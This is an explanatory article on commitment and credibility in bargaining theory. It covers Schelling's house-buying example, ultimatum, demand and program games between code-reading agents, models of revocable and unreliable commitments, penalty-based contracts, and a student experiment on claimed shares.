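# Commitment and Credibility in Bargaining Between Agents That Can Read Each Other's Code

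## What makes a commitment credible in a bargain?

Two or more parties bargain when they would all gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms, as when a union and an employer negotiate wages. Both sides usually prefer a range of possible terms to having no deal, but within that range whatever one side gains the other loses. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Since the 1950s they have paid particular attention to commitment, a step by which a bargainer removes or penalises some of its own later choices, such as accepting less than a stated share. Newer research covers bargaining between computer programs that can read each other's code.

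The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) considers two sides who both know the exact range of possible deals. At any price in that range, at least one of them would give way rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. What each side should hold out for depends on what it expects the other to accept, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it, and this reasoning never settles on one price. Schelling argued that a bargainer can settle the price by giving up some of its own options: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

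Schelling's example is the sale of a house. The buyer values it at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher does little, since the seller knows that he would still gain by paying $17,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off instead of $3,000 better off. The seller knows that he will now refuse any price above $16,000, and accepts that price if she prefers it to no sale. The size of the forfeit matters, because with only $1,000 at stake the buyer would still gain from any price below $19,000, and the seller could hold out for nearly that.

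Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he had this idea as a graduate student and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

### Dividing 100

In a simpler bargain, parties A and B have 100 points to divide, and each cares only about its own points. If they don't agree, each receives its impasse payoff, which is zero unless stated otherwise.

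In the demand game, both agents name a share at the same time. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded; if they add up to more, both get the impasse payoff. Suppose A demands 60 and B demands 40. B would get nothing by demanding 41 and only 39 by demanding 39, and A would likewise lose by demanding more or less than 60. Neither can do better by changing only its own demand, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Every other pair that adds up to exactly 100 is also a Nash equilibrium, such as 50 and 50, or 99 and 1. The concept therefore rules out demands that leave points unclaimed, but it doesn't determine how the points should be divided.

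A Nash equilibrium can even leave both sides with nothing. If both demand 100, both get zero, and neither can do better by changing its demand while the other holds firm. An outcome is efficient if no alternative makes one side better off without making the other worse off. The 60–40 and 99–1 splits are both efficient, so an efficient outcome need not be fair. Double zero is inefficient, and so is a pair of demands for 50 and 40, which leaves 10 points unclaimed.

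A commitment lets one side choose the equilibrium it prefers from the many possible ones. If A can bind itself to demanding 70 of the 100 points, and B learns of this before naming its own share, B's best reply is to demand 30. The commitment doesn't change the total number of points available.

The ultimatum game has the same 100 points and a different procedure. A proposes a division and B accepts or rejects it; rejection gives both the impasse payoff. Here the order of moves permits backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working back to the beginning, and the textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* introduces the method on this very game. The last decision is B's. Offered 1 point, B can have 1 or nothing, and a self-interested B takes the 1. The same holds for every larger offer. A can work this out beforehand, so A offers 1 and keeps 99.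 (At an offer of zero B is indifferent, which is why it is convenient to stop at 1.)

### Why an announcement is not enough

B might try to escape this by announcing, "I will reject less than 40." If A believes it, A's best offer is 40, since A would get nothing by offering less and would give up more than it needs to by offering more. B has no reason to change its plan, because the plan already gets it the full 40 that A offers. So A offering 40 and B planning to reject anything less form a Nash equilibrium.

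But suppose A offers 10 anyway. B must then choose between 10 points and none, and in a single encounter it gains nothing by carrying out the threat. A self-interested B will therefore accept. A can foresee this, so the threat is not credible.

*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Nobel Prize's background paper for that year's economics award, explains that an empty threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium because this kind of equilibrium requires choices to be optimal only in situations that arise when everyone follows the plan. B's refusal never comes up, so it doesn't have to be optimal. In 1965, Reinhard Selten drew on Schelling's analysis of credible commitments to propose a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which also requires a plan to be optimal from every later point the game could reach. B's plan fails this standard because refusing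 is not optimal once A has offered 10.

A threat or promise is credible when the other side has reason to expect its maker to carry it out. B can create that expectation as the house buyer did. Before A makes its proposal, B arranges to forfeit 40 points if it accepts less than 40, so accepting such an offer would leave B with a net loss.

| A's offer to B | B accepts, having made no arrangement | B accepts, having arranged the forfeit | B rejects |
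|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −39 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −30 | 0 |
| 39 | 39 | −1 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Backward induction now favours B. It will reject 39 because accepting would leave it a point worse off, so A offers 40. The threat is worded as before; only B's incentives when it decides have changed. B never incurs the forfeit, which is why the device can require so little sacrifice. Schelling noted that the more certain a threatener is to carry out a threat, the less likely it is to have to.

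With a large enough forfeit, B could go beyond 40 and bind itself to 99, leaving A with 1. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models commitment as a visible refusal of any share below a stated level, and in its one-round game the responder takes the entire surplus. What A can get elsewhere limits how much B can demand. If A has another partner waiting and its impasse payoff is 30, it will walk away from a B that has bound itself to 80, because agreeing would leave it only 20. Schelling listed among the tactic's standing risks that a bargainer may bind itself to a position the other side is unable to concede.

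All of this assumes that B cares only about points. A responder that would enjoy punishing a stingy proposer needs no forfeit, because it already prefers to carry out its threat. Schelling allowed for this when he remarked that a threat based on a desire for revenge is probably most readily available to the truly revengeful. Other responders have to arrange something in advance to make their threats credible.

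### Binding, visible and in time

A credible commitment must, among other things, bind the party that makes it. The Nobel Prize paper says it must be irreversible, or reversible only at a great loss, and adds that commitments that can be undone with little loss will not win large concessions. Schelling pointed out a weakness in his own example, in which a house buyer bets a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. If the third party is easy to reach, the bet only adds another person to the negotiation. Loopholes also weaken a commitment. Once a threat has failed, neither side wants it carried out, so any discretion in its terms lets the party that made it back down, and the other side can foresee this.

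The other side must also learn of the commitment. A union that secretly resolves to strike over any offer below $2 an hour gives up its flexibility for nothing. In Schelling's example, union leaders stir up their members in public until management can see that the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for less. *Strategic moves and commitment*, a set of course notes by Collins, summarizes the requirements in two words, observable and irreversible.

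A third condition is that news of the commitment must arrive while the other side can still respond to it. Schelling imagined a society in which the phrase "cross my heart" binds absolutely. When the parties bargain face to face, whoever says it first wins. But suppose they bargain by post, and the oath takes effect at signature. A signs a letter binding itself to 70, and B, which has not yet received it, signs one binding itself to 60. Both commitments are genuine and become fully visible within days, but each party gets zero. A party known to be out of reach of the post even has an advantage, since nobody can deter it by committing first. Later theorists modelled in detail how a whole sequence of moves affects these incentives.

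People meet these requirements only some of the time. They pledge their reputations, which works if an outside audience can observe both the pledge and the result. They send agents with instructions that nobody can change in time, or governments let a legislature limit what their negotiators can agree to. Schelling thought it remarkable that there is no simple, universal way to commit oneself, and that most of the ways that do exist are ambiguous or only occasionally available.

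Being unable to make a binding commitment hurts people who want to make promises as well as people who want to make threats. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but once free the prisoner has every reason to talk. Both would gain from a binding promise, but they may find no way to make one. For much the same reason, companies have the legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend them money without it.

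### Commitments that depend on the other side

The commitments so far have been unconditional. A party bound to a floor of 40 keeps that floor whatever the other has done. Some purposes require a conditional commitment. In an example from the Nobel Prize paper, two countries dispute a piece of territory, and each can mobilise its army or refrain. A country that mobilises alone takes the territory, but if both mobilise, the likely result is war, which is the worst outcome for each. Suppose Country 1 binds itself to mobilise if and only if Country 2 does. Country 2 then sees that mobilising would probably lead to war, so it refrains, and so does Country 1. If Country 1 had instead committed unconditionally to refrain, Country 2 could have mobilised alone and taken the territory.

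In the example, the conditional threat keeps the peace, but Country 1 could do better if it were free to choose any commitment. The paper lets it choose only between refraining and making the conditional threat. If it could also commit to mobilising whatever Country 2 did, Country 2 would back down and lose the territory.

When both sides can bind themselves, each can make its commitment depend on what the other has committed to, as well as on what the other does. A commitment that depends on the other side's commitment is conditional in the sense used here. It can exploit the other side, and it can still end in conflict. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a deliberately simplified case with two artificial agents, Alice and Bob. If Alice can prove that Bob would eventually accept her demands if she stuck to them, she demands everything. Otherwise she accepts no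 less than half, and fights if they disagree. Applied to the 100 points, this rule gives Alice all 100 if Bob provably yields to any demand. If Bob is bound to claim exactly 50, they split the points evenly. If he is bound to claim 70, they reach an impasse.

Suppose A will settle for 50 if B has committed to do the same, and B will settle for 50 if A has. Ordinary language does not make clear whether either has committed to anything yet.

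### Bargainers made of code

A program game gives such commitments an exact form. It starts from an ordinary game, here the demand game, but each player submits a computer program instead of naming a share. Each program receives the other's source code (the text of its instructions) as input and outputs a demand. The two demands then determine the payoffs as usual. The players submit their programs without having seen each other's, so only the programs read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz published this framework in 2004. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer build on it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), and note that it can model AI agents, institutions that are transparent to each other, or commitments in general.

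Two small programs illustrate how reading an opponent's code can affect a bargain. The first consists of the single line "demand 60". The second demands 40 if its opponent consists of exactly that line, and 50 otherwise. Paired with each other, they divide the points 60 to 40. Two copies of the second program each demand 50 and split the points evenly. Two copies of the first get nothing, and their full access to each other's code makes no difference because neither has any instruction to use it.

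Software might satisfy Schelling's requirements better than a union leader can. A program follows its instructions, and it can be written to run without revising its decision. Its author can make the rule precise enough to leave no room for discretion. Others can copy and inspect the program's text, which they cannot do with a person's resolve. If each program reads the other before producing its demand, information about the other's commitment always arrives in time to affect that demand. DiGiovanni accordingly suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot.

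The argument holds only if the code on display is the code that runs and the owner cannot replace it partway through. Meeting these conditions serves the same purpose as the house seller's visit to the third party. DiGiovanni does not assume that real agents will be able to verify each other's source code, and he lists interpretability tools, which are methods for finding out what is going on inside an AI model, among the possible aids. His agents may also communicate their commitments with a delay, and they may close the channel through which they would learn of the other's. An agent that cannot yet bind itself could have good reason to close that channel, to show a rival that an early, greedy commitment would not influence it. The rival may be doing the same, in which case each may again commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

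## What changes when commitments are made in turn rather than at once?

In the ultimatum game, A can keep 99 of the 100 points, because a self-interested B accepts any offer above zero. The result reverses if B can bind itself before A proposes. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) solves both versions for a pie of 12 euros, where an impasse leaves the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. Without commitments, the proposer keeps all 12, assuming an indifferent responder accepts. If the responder can first commit to a minimum share, it commits to 10 and the proposer offers 10. The responder can't get more, because the proposer would prefer an impasse to keeping less than 2 euros.

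A responder that sets its minimum first faces the same problem as a proposer in the ordinary game. It names a share, and the other side can take the rest or accept the impasse payoff.

When commitments are made in turn, the side that can still adapt after learning of the other's commitment concedes. In the ordinary ultimatum game, A's offer is a commitment because A cannot improve it once B has seen it, so B has to adapt. If B has bound itself before the offer, A has to adapt instead. Agents that can choose when to bind themselves therefore have a reason to do so early.

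Chlaß and Miettinen also consider a version in which both sides can commit before the proposal without seeing each other's choice. Both then learn the two commitments before A proposes. A has nothing to gain by committing. Suppose A binds itself to 60 of the 100 points. If B has bound itself to 50, both get nothing, whereas an uncommitted A would have offered 50 and kept 50. If B has bound itself to 30, A offers 30 and keeps 70 whether or not it has committed. So A should stay uncommitted. But if B expects that, it can safely bind itself to 99, and A gets 1 point.

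The argument needs A to have at least a little doubt about B's commitment. If A were certain that B had claimed 50, it would lose nothing by claiming 50 too, and every pair of commitments that exactly uses up the pie and leaves A at least its impasse payoff is then an equilibrium. (The participants in Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment mostly claimed about half.)

Many negotiations continue after a rejection. In the alternating-offers game, which Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, whoever rejects a proposal makes the next one, and each round of delay reduces the value of what is being divided. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 points that lose a tenth of their value each round, and let x be the number of points a proposer can expect. A responder that rejects an offer becomes the next proposer, which is worth 0.9x to it now. The current proposer has to offer 0.9x, so 100 − x = 0.9x, and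 x is about 52.6.

Miettinen and Perea let both sides commit at the start of every round, at a small cost that rises with the share they claim. The proposer again gains nothing by committing. The responder claims everything except what the proposer could get by waiting a round and becoming the responder itself. The proposer's share x therefore satisfies x = 0.9(100 − x), which gives the proposer 47.4 and the responder 52.6. The exact swap holds when the game has very many rounds, commitments cost almost nothing, and each commitment lapses at the end of its round, like a delegate's instructions for a single meeting. Miettinen and Perea note that commitments lasting into later rounds would bring back costly conflict.

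### Leaders who can promise payments

A party that commits first may also be able to pay the other side to respond in a particular way. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) study a leader that commits to an action, or to choosing between actions at random with stated probabilities, and can also promise another player a payment if a given outcome occurs. When the players are only dividing 100 points, the payments add nothing, because a leader that commits to demanding 99 already gets nearly everything. Payments help when the leader wants the follower to do something that the follower's own payoffs discourage.

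Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which the leader needs both tools. The leader chooses Top or Bottom, the follower chooses Left, Middle or Right, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| Follower's choice | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the leader plays Bottom, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower replies with Middle, and the leader gets 0. The leader would like the follower to choose Left. If it uses only payments, it must pay at least 2 to make Left as good as Middle for the follower, which uses up its whole gain. If it only randomises, a chance of Top makes Middle less attractive, but the follower still prefers Right to Left as long as there is any chance of Bottom.

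Suppose the leader commits to playing Top with probability 1/3 and Bottom with probability 2/3, and promises to pay 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of the follower's three choices then gives it 2/3 on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, though a slightly larger payment would remove the tie. The follower therefore plays Left, and the leader averages 1/3, more than it could have earned with either tool alone.

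With more than two players, players can commit in turn. The second player responds to the first by making its own commitment and promising its own payments to the third. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare this to a company that sets rules and pay scales, within which its division heads set rules and pay for their own staff.

The player that commits first, the leader, can find it hard to work out its best commitment. The calculation is easy with two players and definite actions. For each outcome, the leader subtracts from its own payoff the payment that would compensate the follower for giving up its best alternative, then picks the outcome that leaves it the most. The calculation is still manageable when three players commit in turn to definite actions. If the three may randomise, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. All of these results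 assume that followers observe the leader's commitment perfectly.

### Simultaneous demands

When both sides commit at once, neither can adapt to the other, and the theory no longer predicts which side will concede. They are then playing the demand game, in which every pair of demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, and so is the pair in which both demand everything. Subgame perfection ruled out the empty threat in the ultimatum game, but it rules out none of these equilibria, because neither side makes a later decision that could expose a demand as a bluff.

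John Nash proposed a way to choose among these equilibria in 1953. In his demand game, demands that total 100 always succeed and demands that total 101 always fail. Nash changed the game so that the chance of success falls gradually as the total rises above 100, as it might if the bargainers were slightly unsure how much there was to divide. He then considered what happens as this fall becomes steeper and the game approaches the original one.

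Write p for the chance that the two demands succeed. If A demands x and B demands y, A expects x·p and B expects y·p. One more point of demand gains A roughly p, but it also lowers the chance of success, and A risks losing x each time that happens. At A's best demand the gain and the loss balance:

p = x × (fall in p per extra point).

B's best demand satisfies the same equation with y in place of x. Both sides face the same p and the same fall in p, so x must equal y.

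For example, suppose the chance of success is e^(−t²/200) when the demands exceed 100 by t points. Demands totaling 110 would then succeed about 61% of the time. In equilibrium, each side demands just under 51, and they reach agreement about 98% of the time. If the range over which the chance falls is ten times narrower, each side demands 50.01. The equilibrium in which both sides demand everything disappears, because a side can now improve its chances by lowering its demand.

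The chance of success has to fall slowly at first as the combined demands rise above 100. If it fell sharply right from 100, neither side of a 60–40 split would gain by asking for a little more, and many unequal divisions would remain equilibria.

Unequal impasse payoffs change the result. If A gets 20 from an impasse and B gets nothing, A risks only x − 20 by asking for more, and the same calculation gives 60 to A and 40 to B. In general, Nash's argument leads to the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their impasse payoffs. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, builds a simple model with similar logic, in which both sides choose how tough to be and extra toughness always adds some risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is an even split, unless one side is more averse to risk, in which case that side gets less.

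In Nash's smoothed game, neither side can take back a demand, and each moderates its own because it is unsure whether the two demands will be compatible. Rubinstein's proposals bind for only one round. *Revocable Commitment and Sequential Bargaining* (Muthoo, 1992) combines the two games by letting bargainers revoke their commitments by accepting a lower payoff.

### Taking a demand back at a cost

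Schelling argued that bargainers who commit without knowing of each other's commitments may end in an impasse. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, was the first to model this idea formally. Both sides announce demands at once. If the demands are incompatible, each side chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has offered. Backing down carries a penalty, and each side privately learns the size of its own only after making its demand, but before deciding whether to stick to it.

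Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, works through a slightly simplified version. A side that backs down loses either nothing or more than the entire pie, and the two sides' losses are independent. If the chance of the large loss is 0.6, one equilibrium has both sides demanding 80. A side facing the large loss keeps its demand, because backing down would lose it more than it could gain, and a side facing no loss backs down. Both sides face the large loss 36% of the time, and then they reach an impasse.

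Neither side can improve on this. A side with the high cost gets its 80 when the other backs down, which happens 40% of the time, so it expects 32. A side with no cost can accept the other's offer, which gives it 20 if the other sticks and 50 if both back down and share what is left over. This also averages 32. Demanding only 20 at the start would guarantee an agreement but bring in only 20. If a side demands more than 80, the other can respond by sticking to its own demand, whatever its cost.

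Such an equilibrium exists however likely the high cost is. If the probability of the high cost is below one half, every equilibrium of this version carries some risk of impasse. Crawford had shown that disagreement can occur when high costs are rare, and other researchers later extended his result to common ones.

Two assumptions produce these impasses. The bargainers make their demands before they know the cost of backing down, and that cost does not depend on how much they concede. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) changes both. Each side knows the costs in advance, and they rise with the size of the concession. The game then has a single equilibrium, with no impasse, and each side gets a larger share when its own marginal cost of backing down (the cost of conceding a little more) is higher. A union leader who will lose more votes with every cent conceded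 can therefore expect a better wage deal than one whose members don't mind.

Muthoo used the Nash bargaining solution to determine the outcome when demands are incompatible. Dutta instead let each side choose, as in Crawford's model, between sticking to its demand and backing down, which makes it easier to see why extreme demands fail. Suppose A demands 90 and B demands 10, and a side that backs down loses an extra point as a penalty for every point it concedes. B can do better by demanding 30. If B then backed down to 10, the 20-point penalty would leave it with −10, which is worse than an impasse, so B will stick. If A backs down to 70, the same penalty leaves it with 50. A therefore backs down, and B gets 30 instead of 10.

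A's greed gave B its commitment, because an offer of only 10 left B with almost nothing to gain by conceding. The same manoeuvre fails against a demand for 50. B would have to ask for more than 100 before its own concession became worse than an impasse, and A would refuse to concede once B asked for more than 75. Dutta calculates which divisions can survive all such manoeuvres:

| A's cost per point conceded | B's cost per point conceded | A's share in equilibrium |
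|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 to 75 |
| 20 | 10 | 64.5 to 67.7 |

If a_cost and b_cost are A's and B's costs of backing down, A's largest share is 100 × (1 + a_cost) / (1 + a_cost + b_cost), and B's is the same formula with a_cost and b_cost swapped. These outcomes are all efficient because, in equilibrium, the demands are compatible and neither side incurs its cost of backing down.

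As both costs grow, the range shrinks to a single division, which splits the points in proportion to the costs. A gets two thirds if its cost is twice B's. In the limit, backing down is impossible and the game is again Nash's demand game, for which Nash's argument gives an even split. The two approaches make commitment slightly imperfect in different ways, and their divisions still differ as the imperfection disappears. Predicting how a bargain will end therefore requires knowing how the commitments are imperfect, as well as that they are nearly unbreakable.

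Dutta next restored the uncertainty and let the cost take any value from zero to more than the pie. Both sides learn the actual costs almost exactly before they decide whether to stick to their demands. If they face the same unknown cost, the equilibria with disagreement vanish. A larger demand leaves the other side less to gain by conceding and so makes it more likely to stick, which means each side would prefer to have the smaller demand. The small remaining error in what the two sides observe matters, because disagreement returns in an example Dutta gives without that error.

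In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2024) centres a longer bargaining game on the link between demands and commitment power. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately in this game. Dutta models familiarity by requiring that they would renegotiate an outcome that is bad for both.

### Attempts that may fail

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen use a simpler model of commitment, in which each side either commits to a share or stays flexible. Once a commitment holds, the side that made it can't pay to undo it. In *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), commitments always hold and cost a little to make. There are only two equilibria without randomising, and in each, one side gets the whole surplus. The only symmetric equilibrium ends in disagreement most of the time.

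Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the argument that bargainers will not avoid this by committing to something moderate. Suppose the two sides split the points evenly if both stay flexible. Neither side then has a reason to commit to 50 or less, because it would do at least as well by staying flexible and would avoid the cost of committing. So A can expect B either to stay flexible or to commit to more than 50.

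A could commit to 60, or it could commit to 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise stay flexible. If B is flexible, the first option yields 60 and the second yields 80 on average. If B has committed to more than 50, the first option always ends in an impasse. The second can't do worse, and it incurs the cost less often. The same reasoning rules out every demand between 50 and 100, so A's only remaining choices are to demand everything or stay flexible.

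In the symmetric equilibrium, both sides randomise between committing to claim everything and staying flexible. If committing deducts 1 point, each side claims everything 98% of the time. Against such an opponent, a flexible side gets 50 points 2% of the time, or 1 point on average. A side that claims everything gets 100 points 2% of the time and always loses 1 point for committing, so it also averages 1. The two sides reach an impasse about 96% of the time, and a smaller deduction would make an impasse even more likely.

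In their 2008 article, Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that attempts to commit can fail. In Dutta's description of the model, an attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, and a bargainer whose attempt fails has to back down. An attempt might fail because an owner can still replace the program that will bargain on their behalf.

In the running example, suppose that each attempt to commit to claiming all 100 points succeeds with probability 0.6, and that no points are deducted for trying. A side may instead wait, making no attempt and taking whatever the other leaves. If no attempt succeeds, the two sides split the points evenly.

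Suppose both sides try to commit. With probability 0.36, both commitments stick and neither side gets anything. With probability 0.24, only A's commitment sticks and A gets 100. With probability 0.16, neither sticks and each side gets 50. A therefore expects 24 + 8 = 32, and so does B. If A tries to commit while B waits, A gets 100 with probability 0.6 and 50 otherwise, so A averages 80 and B averages 20. If both wait, each gets 50.

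| A's and B's expected points | B attempts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A attempts | 32, 32 | 80, 20 |
| A waits | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

Attempting to commit earns A 12 points more than waiting if B also attempts, and 30 more if B waits. The same holds for B, so both attempt, and each gets 32 instead of the 50 each would get if both waited. Claiming less than 100 wouldn't help either side, because a smaller demand is no more likely to stick and still conflicts with the other side's.

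The pattern holds for any probability q strictly between 0 and 1 that an attempt sticks, not just 0.6. Attempting against another attempt gains 50q(1 − q) points, which is positive throughout that range. The example's conclusion would still hold with a penalty of up to 12 points per attempt. When attempts are certain to stick, the gain falls to zero, and any penalty makes waiting the better reply to an attempt. Perfectly reliable commitments therefore allow an outcome in which one side yields, whereas with unreliable ones each side keeps trying because the other might fail.

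Suppose instead that A tries to commit first, and B sees whether the attempt has stuck before deciding what to do. If it has, B gives way, since it would get nothing in any case. If it has failed, B makes its own attempt, and A can only adapt. A now expects 60 points from the cases in which it succeeds and 8 from those in which both fail, for a total of 68. B expects 32, the same as with simultaneous attempts. The impasse has disappeared, and A gains all 36 of the points that simultaneous attempts wasted on average.

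Much of this depends on the assumption that a demand for everything is as likely to stick as a modest one. Dutta objects to this assumption in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. If each side chooses whether to stick to its demand, a side that faces a demand for everything gains nothing by conceding, so a greedy demand makes the opponent more likely to hold out. In his model with a range of costs and nearly public information, demanding the entire pie is never an equilibrium. A fixed probability of sticking suits a commitment whose success depends on outside events, such as whether a message arrives, but it is less convincing for a politician who weighs the embarrassment of retreating against the terms on offer.

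How long a commitment lasts also matters. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments last until they decay at random, and a bargainer without one can make a new one. The two sides begin with incompatible commitments and wait in a war of attrition until one commitment decays. They eventually agree, on terms that are more equal when commitments decay faster. In Miettinen and Perea's model, commitments always lapse after one round, which avoids the delay.

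Adding parties doesn't solve the problem if all of them must agree. In *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg find that an inefficient equilibrium always exists under a unanimity rule. Efficient equilibria also exist unless commitments are sufficiently likely to fail. So making commitments less reliable can make a negotiation less likely to succeed, which is surprising given the damage that rigid commitments do.

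### When today's division becomes the precedent

In the models so far, the parties make a single division and have no further dealings. Pei studies two players who divide a new pie in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to at least half. Incompatible commitments destroy that period's pie. If both players stay flexible, they apply the status quo, which is the last division they carried out. A player that gives way in one period therefore also weakens its position in later ones.

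Pei shows that when past divisions set the status quo, there are equilibria in which both players commit to exactly half in almost every period, even though the lasting value of winning once might seem to make them tougher. These equilibria require players who care enough about the future and commitments that cost little. If the status quo changed for reasons unrelated to the players' behaviour, they would never commit to anything short of the whole pie, as in the single game.

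In Pei's equilibrium, both players randomise. They nearly always commit to half, sometimes stay flexible, and very occasionally claim the whole pie. It would not be an equilibrium for both to commit to half every time. If B were sure to do so, A could stay flexible, avoid the cost of committing, and still get the other half. But if A were flexible, B would want to claim everything and set a precedent it could profit from for a long time.

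Being flexible is dangerous because the other player occasionally makes a greedy claim. A flexible player that meets one gets nothing in that period, and the resulting status quo gives it nothing afterwards. A player that has committed to half also loses that period's pie, but the fair status quo survives. The cost of committing is therefore a form of insurance against a bad precedent. The greedy claim is a gamble that succeeds only if the other player is flexible.

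The probabilities can be very lopsided. Suppose a payoff one period later is worth 99% as much as the same payoff now, half a pie gives a player 70% of the satisfaction of a whole one, and committing takes away 1% of that satisfaction. Under Pei's equations, each player then commits to half about 97.7% of the time, stays flexible about 2.3% of the time, and claims everything roughly once in 7,000 periods.

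Pei measures efficiency by the players' total satisfaction and assumes that each additional piece of the pie adds less satisfaction than the one before, so an even split maximises the total. If players cared only about their number of points, as A and B do, giving everything to one player would produce the same total as an even split.

Pei also requires that the equilibria waste almost nothing under any status quo, including ones the players never reach. This rules out supporting fair shares by threatening to destroy pies for years after any greedy claim, a punishment both players would want to abandon when the time came. A player who does obtain nearly the whole pie as a precedent can therefore expect to keep nearly all of it.

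Pei's theorem shows that fair equilibria exist, but not that players would find them. It also assumes that players can't revoke their commitments within a period and that those commitments expire when the period ends. The most important difference from the single game is that conceding now hurts a player in later periods.

### Contracts with a price for leaving

A commitment can also cause waste after the bargain by holding the parties to a deal that has since become bad. In most early systems for automated negotiation, a contract between self-interested programs was binding whatever happened next. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed contracts that set a penalty for each party, which it can pay to the other to leave at any time. The size of the penalty determines the strength of the commitment, from none when the penalty is zero to nearly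 full when it is high.

A contract could instead list what should happen in each possible future event. Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with this for automated agents. Their owners may not know all the relevant events, the number of combinations can become enormous, and sometimes only one party can observe an event and has a reason to lie about it. If agents can leave by paying a penalty, each can respond to its own news, and nobody has to verify the events.

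Such a contract can make a deal possible, as in the following example. A buyer needs a task done. If it signs nothing now, it will later find another supplier for either 30 or 90, with equal chances, so it expects to pay 60. A seller can earn 65 doing the same task for someone else. The buyer would pay at most 60 under a binding contract and the seller would accept no less than 65, so they can't agree on one.

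Now suppose they agree on a price of 70, with a penalty of 10 if the buyer leaves. If the outside price is 30, the buyer leaves and pays 40 in all. If it is 90, the buyer stays and pays 70. The buyer's expected cost is 55, which is 5 less than before. The seller receives 70 if the buyer stays, or the penalty of 10 plus 65 from the other customer if the buyer leaves. It expects 72.5, which is 7.5 more than before.

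Self-interested agents sometimes stay in a contract they should leave, because each would prefer the other to leave first and pay the penalty. Suppose both sides may receive outside offers, and a buyer with a contract at 50 and a penalty of 10 for leaving finds another supplier at 35. Leaving would cost the buyer 45, a saving of 5. But the buyer thinks there is an even chance that the seller, who decides second, will leave and owe it a penalty of 10. If the buyer stays and the seller leaves, the buyer pays the new supplier 35 and receives 10, for a net cost of 25. If the seller also stays, the buyer pays 50. Staying therefore costs the buyer 37.5 on average, which is less than 45, so it stays. Both sides may reason this way and remain in a contract that at least one of them should have left.

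Sandholm and Lesser prove that letting parties leave a deal by paying a penalty can raise both parties' expected payoffs above what full commitment offers, and can enable deals that full commitment rules out. This holds whether the parties decide in turn or at the same time whether to leave. It requires enforceable penalties and a real chance that better opportunities will turn up.

These contracts also differ from Schelling's house buyer example in who receives the penalty. The buyer arranged to forfeit money to an outsider if he paid above a certain price, so that he could refuse to go higher. Sandholm and Lesser's parties set the penalties together and pay them to each other, so leaving only moves money between them. A penalty low enough to let an agent leave when it should is also little help in extracting concessions, because the other side knows that the agent can afford to pay it.

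## Do people use the power to commit as the theory predicts?

The predictions so far mostly assume bargainers who care only about their own payoffs and expect the same of each other. But in ordinary ultimatum experiments, proposers typically offer 40 to 50% of the total, and responders usually reject offers of 20% or less. Chlaß and Miettinen ran an experiment with 288 students in Jena, Germany, to find out what happens when people can also bind themselves. They published a peer-reviewed version of the study in January 2026.

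Each student was either a proposer or a responder for 16 rounds and met a new partner in every round. Each pair had 12 euros to divide in whole euros, and an impasse left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. The game had three versions, and 96 students played each one.

In the ultimatum version, the responder states the smallest offer they will accept, and the proposer makes an offer without seeing this number. In the second version, the proposer sees the number first, and the responder can raise it afterwards but can't lower it. The number binds the responder in both versions, so the main difference is whether the proposer knows it before making the offer. In the third version, both students simultaneously name a minimum share, see each other's, and then play the ultimatum game within those limits. If the two minimums add up to more than 12 euros, they reach an impasse.

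In theory, a self-interested proposer keeps all 12 euros in the ultimatum version. In the other two, the responder should claim 10, leaving the proposer only the 2 euros they would get from an impasse, and a proposer who can commit should choose not to.

### What the students claimed

No responder committed to 10, and most committed to 6, half of the 12 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate the average at about 6.4, but their statistical method treats a claim of 6 as lying anywhere between 6 and 6.99, so it would have given an average of about 6.5 if every responder had claimed exactly 6. Their estimate is therefore consistent with the typical responder asking for half.

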